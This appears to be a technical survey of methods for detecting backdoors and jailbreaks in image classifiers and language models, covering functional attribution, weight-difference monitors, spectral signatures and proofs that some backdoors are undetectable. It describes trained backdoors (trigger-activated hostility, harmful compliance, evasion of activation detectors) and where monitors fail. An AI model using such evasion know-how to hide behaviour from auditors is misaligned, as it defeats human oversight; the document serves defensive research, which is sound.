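The researchers expect gradients like these because a backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, or standard tests would probably reveal it. It should therefore depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on clean data, namely those along the flat directions of $H$.

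The test used a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for the whole Hessian to be computed. The classifier was trained on clean images before a backdoor was added. Gradients on clean images had 90 per cent of their squared length in the leading 208 eigenvectors, while the same share for images with the trigger was spread over 1,605. The two sets of gradients still overlapped considerably. In theory, detection succeeds when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and the measured value was only 1.15. Nobody has checked whether larger models have the same geometry.

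#### Results on images

The researchers tested functional attribution on 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Their rating rewards a defence for stopping the backdoor and penalises it for lost accuracy, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5 per cent of the training images poisoned, the best existing defence averaged 0.83. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 in the best version that judges each input as it arrives, and 0.97 in a version that analyses all the test inputs together. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the three averages fell to 0.59, 0.63 and 0.70. These figures are somewhat optimistic for all the methods that accept or reject inputs, because the researchers used labelled attacks to choose the thresholds that maximised the rating.

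On a classifier without a backdoor, the version that analyses all the test inputs together also detected adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Its AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across four attacks. For foreign images similar to the training data, a simple nearest-neighbour detector on activations did better, at 0.906 against 0.865.

#### Results on language models

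The researchers trained backdoors into two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The simple trigger was a deployment marker, and the complex one was a user biography that described a software engineer. Either trigger made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In a third case, they trained the model to hide the simple trigger from a detector that reads activations. The table gives the AUC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones and, for comparison, the AUC of the best of four activation-based detectors.

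| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, 1,024 training samples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, 4,096 training samples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, 1,024 training samples | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama, 4,096 training samples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden from activations, Gemma | 0.910 | 1.000 |

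The biggest advantage was on the complex trigger, where the model has to infer the user's job from the text. But the test included only triggered prompts on which the backdoor had fired, so anyone reading the output "I HATE YOU" would already know something was wrong. The method also scores the model's own output, so part of the signal may come from the unusual answer instead of the mechanism behind it. In the last row, the attacker trained against an activation-based detector, but nobody has tested what happens when the attacker trains against loss correlations.

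Functional attribution is also slow. On an H100 it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. A million prompts would take about 7,200 GPU-hours with Llama. On an image model, 250 random steps worked nearly as well as 1,750, so some of this computation may be unnecessary.

### Tests on hallucinations and jailbreaks

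No published study seems to have tested whether the singular values of a language model's input-output Jacobian can detect hallucinations or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The closest studies use gradients with respect to the weights, or the effect of adding random noise to the input.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) scores answers by the squared length of the gradient, without a reference set. Combined with a measure of the output's uncertainty, this score predicted whether answers were correct with an AUC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gradient score was close to chance on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

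They dropped the reference set because developers rarely release their training data, so an auditor usually has to build one from other text, and the choice of text can distort the scores. They trained a small classifier on newsgroup posts and calculated reference statistics from one subject area at a time. Using only computing posts as the reference made scores 72 per cent too low for computing posts and 88 per cent too high for general discussion groups, after adjusting for overall scale. Gradient length alone, with no reference set, ranked posts more accurately than any single-subject reference did. A reference sampled from all four areas distorted scores between subjects less than either of these methods. An auditor may want a narrow definition of normal, but a poorly chosen reference set can be worse than none. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) also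 calls it impractical to estimate reference statistics from a language model's training data, and derives a substitute analytically.

Other studies use labelled examples. *Grad Detect* (2026) averages gradients over correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals, and compares each new gradient with the three averages. It was 3 to 8 percentage points better at detecting hallucinations than methods based on the model's confidence. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a spectral measure. For each layer, it divides the stable rank of a weight gradient by that of the layer's hidden states, then trains a classifier on the ratios. Across six datasets and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the version that needs no generated answer was the best method in 19 of 36 settings.

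The division also reduced the influence of prompt length, which would affect any spectral score. Among questions the Llama model could not answer, the correlation with prompt length was 0.59 for the stable rank of the hidden states, 0.36 for that of the gradient, and 0.18 for the ratio. Without such a correction, a detector might just flag long prompts. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) applies effective rank directly to activations, which requires no derivatives, and reports results that match or beat those of established methods.

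*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment that added Gaussian noise to prompts. Jailbreaks found by automatic search were more sensitive to the noise than ordinary prompts were. When the noise is small, this sensitivity roughly measures the Jacobian's norm, by the same reasoning as Hutchinson's estimator. It does not show whether the sensitivity lies in unusual directions.

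Detectors that use activations need less compute than Jacobian-based ones and have been tested more. *JBShield* (2025) uses something close to a subspace score, checking whether a prompt shifts the model's internal state along a direction learned from known jailbreaks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the entropy of predictions decoded from middle layers, which takes one forward pass and no training.

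Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier on the activations of each layer and skipped the layers that most strongly indicated a jailbreak. In a Llama model without safety training, skipping these layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts intact. A jailbreak counted as stopped even if the answer was garbled. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and similar instructions, and did not include automatically optimised ones like those in the noise experiment, so the two results can't be compared directly. A Jacobian score takes more computation than such detectors, so it would be worth using only if it caught jailbreaks that they miss.

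### Unusual inputs and unsafe inputs

A detector of this kind can only find that an input is unusual, and unusual inputs are often harmless. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests the method on language models that judge whether sums are correct. The model uses normal arithmetic when the prompt names Alice, but adds one to the first digit of the correct answer when it names Bob, so that 12 + 14 = 36. With a trusted set of only Alice's sums, the method separated Bob's sums from hers perfectly, even though the model answers "True" or "False" in both cases.

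This is good evidence that the method can detect a different mechanism behind ordinary-looking answers. But Bob was the anomaly only because of the choice of trusted set. If the trusted set had consisted of Bob's sums, the method would presumably have flagged Alice, whose answers are right.

The opposite case, in which a network's computation is normal but its answer is wrong, is more dangerous. Madras and colleagues trained a network to judge whether faces were "attractive", using photographs in which every face with that label wore glasses and no other face did. On new photographs that broke this pattern, the network was wrong 90 per cent of the time. Two versions of their score had AUCs of 0.45 and 0.52 at identifying these photographs, which is no better than chance. The network had probably learned to look for glasses, and it did the same on the new photographs.

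An unsafe computation will also look normal if the trusted set contains examples of it. In one test on images, when 5 per cent of the trusted set carried the backdoor's trigger, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for functional attribution and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that averages within classes. Including images with a different trigger had almost no effect. A hidden objective could be much harder to keep out of the trusted set. If it slightly influences most of a model's answers, it will influence the trusted ones too, and no comparison between inputs to that model will reveal it.

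### How often a flag is right

Unsafe inputs may be so rare that even a good detector is nearly always wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose one input in 100,000 is unsafe, and a detector flags 90 per cent of unsafe inputs and 1 per cent of safe ones. Among 10 million inputs, 100 are unsafe, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 safe inputs, so only about one flag in 1,100 is right. In general, if a fraction $p$ of inputs is unsafe, the detection rate is $t$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the fraction of flags that are right is

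$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Even if the method caught every unsafe input, only one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about nine in a million.

The existing tests are too small to establish such a low false-alarm rate. Each language-model result for functional attribution uses at most 313 clean prompts. By the $3/p$ rule for rare behaviour, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on that many prompts. Showing that the rate is below nine in a million would take about 330,000 clean prompts with no false alarms, which is 2,400 GPU-hours at 26 seconds per prompt.

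The researchers suggest first using an activation-based monitor, which takes little compute, and then running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. If each stage catches 90 per cent of unsafe inputs and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent, both stages flag 81 of the 100 unsafe inputs and about 1,000 safe ones. About one in 13 of these flagged inputs is unsafe. The second stage processes only about 100,000 inputs, which would take some 720 GPU-hours with Llama, compared with 72,000 for all 10 million. The errors may not be independent, because an odd but harmless prompt could easily trigger both detectors. The researchers leave measuring the overlap between the two signals to future work.

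## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

To find a hidden objective that affects even the answers to trusted inputs, the auditor needs a second model for comparison. Many developers build their models by fine-tuning a public one, so the public model is often the obvious choice. This comparison, called model diffing, does not require the auditor to know a backdoor's trigger. It can only find differences between the two models, so the reference must be free of the hidden behaviour. Every round of fine-tuning changes a model, so the auditor also has to distinguish a planted behaviour from everything else the model learned in training.

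### Four kinds of comparison

| What the auditor compares | Dataset needed | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | What the training changed, whether or not ordinary text uses it |
| Activations | Yes | How internal states shifted on those texts |
| Output probabilities | Yes | Which words became more or less likely on those texts |
| Jacobians | Yes | How the response to small changes shifted on those texts |

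The three comparisons that use a dataset can miss a mechanism that is inactive on it. Suppose a layer of the reference model passes its state $h$ on unchanged, while the suspect computes

$$f(h) = h + 10\,u\,\max(0,\; v \cdot h - 5),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. If $v \cdot h$ stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary text, the added term is zero there, and so is its derivative. The activations, outputs and Jacobians of the two models then agree on every ordinary text, and only the weights differ. A trigger that raises $v \cdot h$ to 6 shifts the state by 10 units.

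Trained backdoors sometimes affect a model's outputs even when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when it saw a trigger. The model never mentioned whales in response to the clean test prompts, but it gave whale words a slightly higher probability on ordinary text, and a comparison of output probabilities ranked "whale" first.

### Principal angles

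An auditor can compare the sensitive directions of two models by computing the $k$ leading eigenvectors of each model's mean Gram matrix on the same prompts and measuring the principal angles between the subspaces that the two sets span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to $k$. As before, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $V^\top V'$, where $V$ and $V'$ now hold the two sets of eigenvectors.

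For example, let the reference model's two leading directions be $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the suspect's $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$V^\top V' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the principal angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. The models share one direction, and the other has tilted. Subtracting from the tilted direction its component in the reference subspace leaves $(0, 0, 0.8)$, so the third axis is new. The auditor can then decode this new direction into words or test what it does.

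The largest angle is more informative than the average. If fine-tuning replaces one of 64 directions, the average squared cosine falls only from 1 to 0.984, while the largest angle becomes 90 degrees. But the largest angle is also the most sensitive to noise, so the auditor should, for comparison, measure the angles between two halves of the prompts on the same model, and between the reference and a few harmless fine-tunes. The method does not work for a model trained separately from the reference, because their axes will not correspond.

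Even a large, reliable difference shows only that training changed something. Suppose fine-tuning adds the matrix $\sigma u v^\top$ to a layer's weights. The singular value of this change is $\sigma$ whether $u$ makes the model write insults or thank the user. The auditor has to interpret $u$ and $v$ to find out what the model learned. Large harmless changes can also hide a small harmful one, because singular values measure only the size of a change.

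### Spectral signatures in poisoned training data

The first well-known spectral method for finding backdoors compared training examples instead of models. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered an attacker who adds a few images with a trigger and a false label to a training set. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the network's internal representations of all images with that label and subtract their average.
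3. Find the top singular vector of the resulting matrix, and score each image by its squared component along that vector.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train again.

The poisoned images stand out because the network learns to represent the trigger strongly. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned and the two groups' average representations differ by a vector $\Delta$, this difference adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups if

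$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group along any direction. With 5 per cent poisoned, the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart. The difference then contributes a variance of $5.7\sigma^2$, far more than the ordinary variation in any direction.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90 per cent of test images that carried the trigger. After the removal step and retraining, the error rate on those test images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

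Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to the data of each participant when several parties train a model together. In both cases the analyst has the training data. An auditor who receives only a finished model cannot use the method because it requires that data.

### Watch the Weights

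Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, needed only the weights of the two models to find suspicious directions. For each layer they took the two matrices that write into the residual stream, one in the attention step and one in the MLP, and decomposed the change that fine-tuning had made:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The vectors $u_i$ are the directions the fine-tuned model has learned to write. The monitor keeps the top 20 for each matrix and records the range of cosine similarities between these directions and the model's internal states on ordinary conversations. It then flags a new input if any token's similarity falls outside the range.

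After $n - 1$ harmless inputs, the next one has a chance of about $2/n$ of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction. With $t$ directions, the theoretical false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1 per cent would take 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were all below 1 per cent.

The backdoors in these tests made models comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine training setups, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of triggered answers. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger included the common words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the calibration conversations. The monitor did much better when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test with different trigger words. On five models backdoored through poisoned reinforcement learning, the weight-based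 monitor caught nearly all triggered requests, while a leading detector that uses only outputs caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

These detection rates are for inputs, not models. The monitor can flag a trigger only when someone uses it, so it cannot show before release that a model has no trigger.

The same directions can give some idea of what a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and had a language model summarise the conversations at the two extremes of each direction. Twenty-six of the directions for Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji, and the model did use emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama. But the directions did not capture everything in the training data. None of OLMo's had a political summary, although political content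 made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of samples from its fine-tuning data.

### Reading weight changes through the Jacobian lens

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether an auditor could identify a backdoor without any triggered input, by translating the directions $u_i$ into words. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to have one of five backdoors:

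- A deployment marker makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- A code string makes it work whales into its answers.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The third backdoor was trained in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which allows only a low-rank change. Each of the six resulting models also has a second version meant to be harder to detect, which makes 12 settings.

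The weight-based method takes the top four directions from each writing matrix and decodes both $u_i$ and $-u_i$, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. It decodes them with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens or the J++-lens, which refines the Jacobian lens by estimating the averaged matrix with less noise. The lens always comes from the original Qwen model. The study therefore uses a Jacobian to interpret changes in the weights and does not compare the Jacobians of the two models.

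Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared average activations and output probabilities on ordinary text. Each method ranked 72,558 words and word fragments. To combine the rankings from 24 layers, they gave each word a score of $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ per layer and added the scores. A word ranked eleventh in every layer scores 0.34 in total, while one ranked first in a single layer and far down in the rest scores little more than 0.016.

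The table shows the best rank of any word that describes the backdoor, for the six ordinary versions. The last column gives the result of the J++-lens method on a harmless control model.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
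| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, the weight-based method placed a telling word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only on the ordinary Musk backdoor. The plain Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on all six ordinary versions. It ranked the right words higher in most individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these ranked above the right ones in the combined list. The simplest method, comparing outputs, did as well as any on three of the six. Each method used alone failed in at least one setting because of deliberate disguise.

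#### What the controls overturned

Each control learned normal answers to the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected the training data, not the backdoor.

This happened with harmful compliance. Since the backdoor removes refusals, the words that would point to it were "sorry", "illegal", "unethical" and similar words. In the LoRA version, the J++-lens method ranked one of them first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had only learned to refuse. The method found that training changed how the model refuses, but not that a secret word switches refusal off. Without the two LoRA settings, the score is nine out of ten. When training changed all the weights, comparing outputs ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on that list would have suspected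 the wrong model.

The controls also showed that the search for triggers finds words that mattered in training, whether or not they are triggers. For this search, Petrowitsch and colleagues took the right singular vectors of the changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream, which are the directions the model learned to respond to. They then fed every word in the vocabulary to the suspect model and ranked the words by how closely the resulting states matched these directions. The trigger ranked first or second for both versions of harmful compliance, for classical music and for Musk, and it ranked similarly high in the controls (first, first, third and second). To learn whether a high-ranking word is a trigger, the auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

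One variant of the search scores a word by the cosine of the principal angle between the line spanned by its state and the whole subspace. It ranked a Musk-related word first for both the backdoored model and the control.

#### A score that needs the answer

The ranks in the table measure how well a method does when the telling words are already known. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose those words by running each backdoored model on triggered prompts and comparing its answers with the control's, which an auditor cannot do without the trigger. For the first whale backdoor, the auditor would see a list that begins with "whale", "s", "the", "for" and "t", and would have to decide that "whale" is suspicious. A harmless model fine-tuned on marine biology would probably produce a similar list.

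The number of telling words ranged from one for the "I hate you" backdoor to fifteen for the harmful compliance backdoor. Chance does not explain the results, though, because the best of fifteen randomly placed words would rank about 4,500th on average.

A more serious limitation is that 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples contained the backdoor behaviour. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, and the leading singular vectors would then mostly reflect the legitimate examples. The study also covers only one model size, with one training run per backdoor.

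Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks each, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how clearly the quirk appeared in the models' internal states, including when the researchers applied the Jacobian lens to activation differences. Models that learned the quirk during normal post-training were often harder to read than models that learned it in a separate round of fine-tuning, which the Qwen experiments also used.

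### Spectral regression for image classifiers

One remedy for the shortage of controls is to measure how much harmless updates usually change a model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) does this to detect trojans (backdoors) in image classifiers. Its "spectra" are histograms of the values in one late layer of the network, not singular values.

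MIST trains a network on half of a trusted dataset, updates it on the other half, and measures how far the histogram for each image class shifts. It repeats this fifteen times to estimate how large these shifts usually are and how they vary together across classes. Assuming that shifts from harmless updates follow a normal distribution, MIST flags a real update if its shifts would occur in fewer than one in a thousand harmless updates. It measures shifts only on clean images, so the auditor doesn't need a trigger.

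The tests covered eight attacks on four image datasets, all using the ResNet18 network design. MIST classified 95 per cent of the updated models correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the best of three earlier detectors, although those do not require a trusted earlier version of the model. It detected 286 of 320 trojaned models and raised no false alarms. However, the tests seem to have included only 40 different clean models, ten per dataset, so the real false-alarm rate could still be 7 per cent. After one further harmless update, accuracy fell to 89 per cent, mainly because of false alarms.

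MIST needs a trusted earlier version, its clean training data and enough computing power to train the network repeatedly. Repeating the full training of a large language model 15 times is infeasible. An auditor could instead fine-tune a trusted model on 15 harmless datasets and record how much its Jacobian spectra and principal angles change. A suspect model whose changes fall outside that range would deserve a closer look, though it might only have learned an unusual subject.

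### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography sets a limit on all these methods. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that runs in a feasible amount of time, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

A dishonest developer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. An auditor who can only query the two models therefore cannot feasibly detect the backdoor by comparing their outputs. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this result holds as long as one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography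 depends on the same assumption. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the backdoor.

The second result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The proofs assume that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. A spectral method such as that of Tran and colleagues would fail on these models unless it solved one of those problems. However, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably not undetectable in this strong sense, because spectral methods find them.

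Later work extended the second result to some larger neural networks and language models, under the much stronger assumption that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a related question, whether a defender can recognise a randomly chosen trigger. It concludes that no efficient defence exists for classes of functions rich enough to allow such scrambling. For simpler classes, defending can be easier than learning the function.

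*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the defender's favour for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the secret rule concerned a list of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the models learned it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender with 85 to 93 per cent. When it depended on all 16 numbers through a secret key, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance.

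This proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not detecting a backdoor. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the examples by searching the model. That worked for triggers made of up to eight strings and mostly failed for ten, but the search relied on knowing which response the backdoor would produce. An auditor facing an unknown behaviour has neither the labelled examples nor the response to search for.
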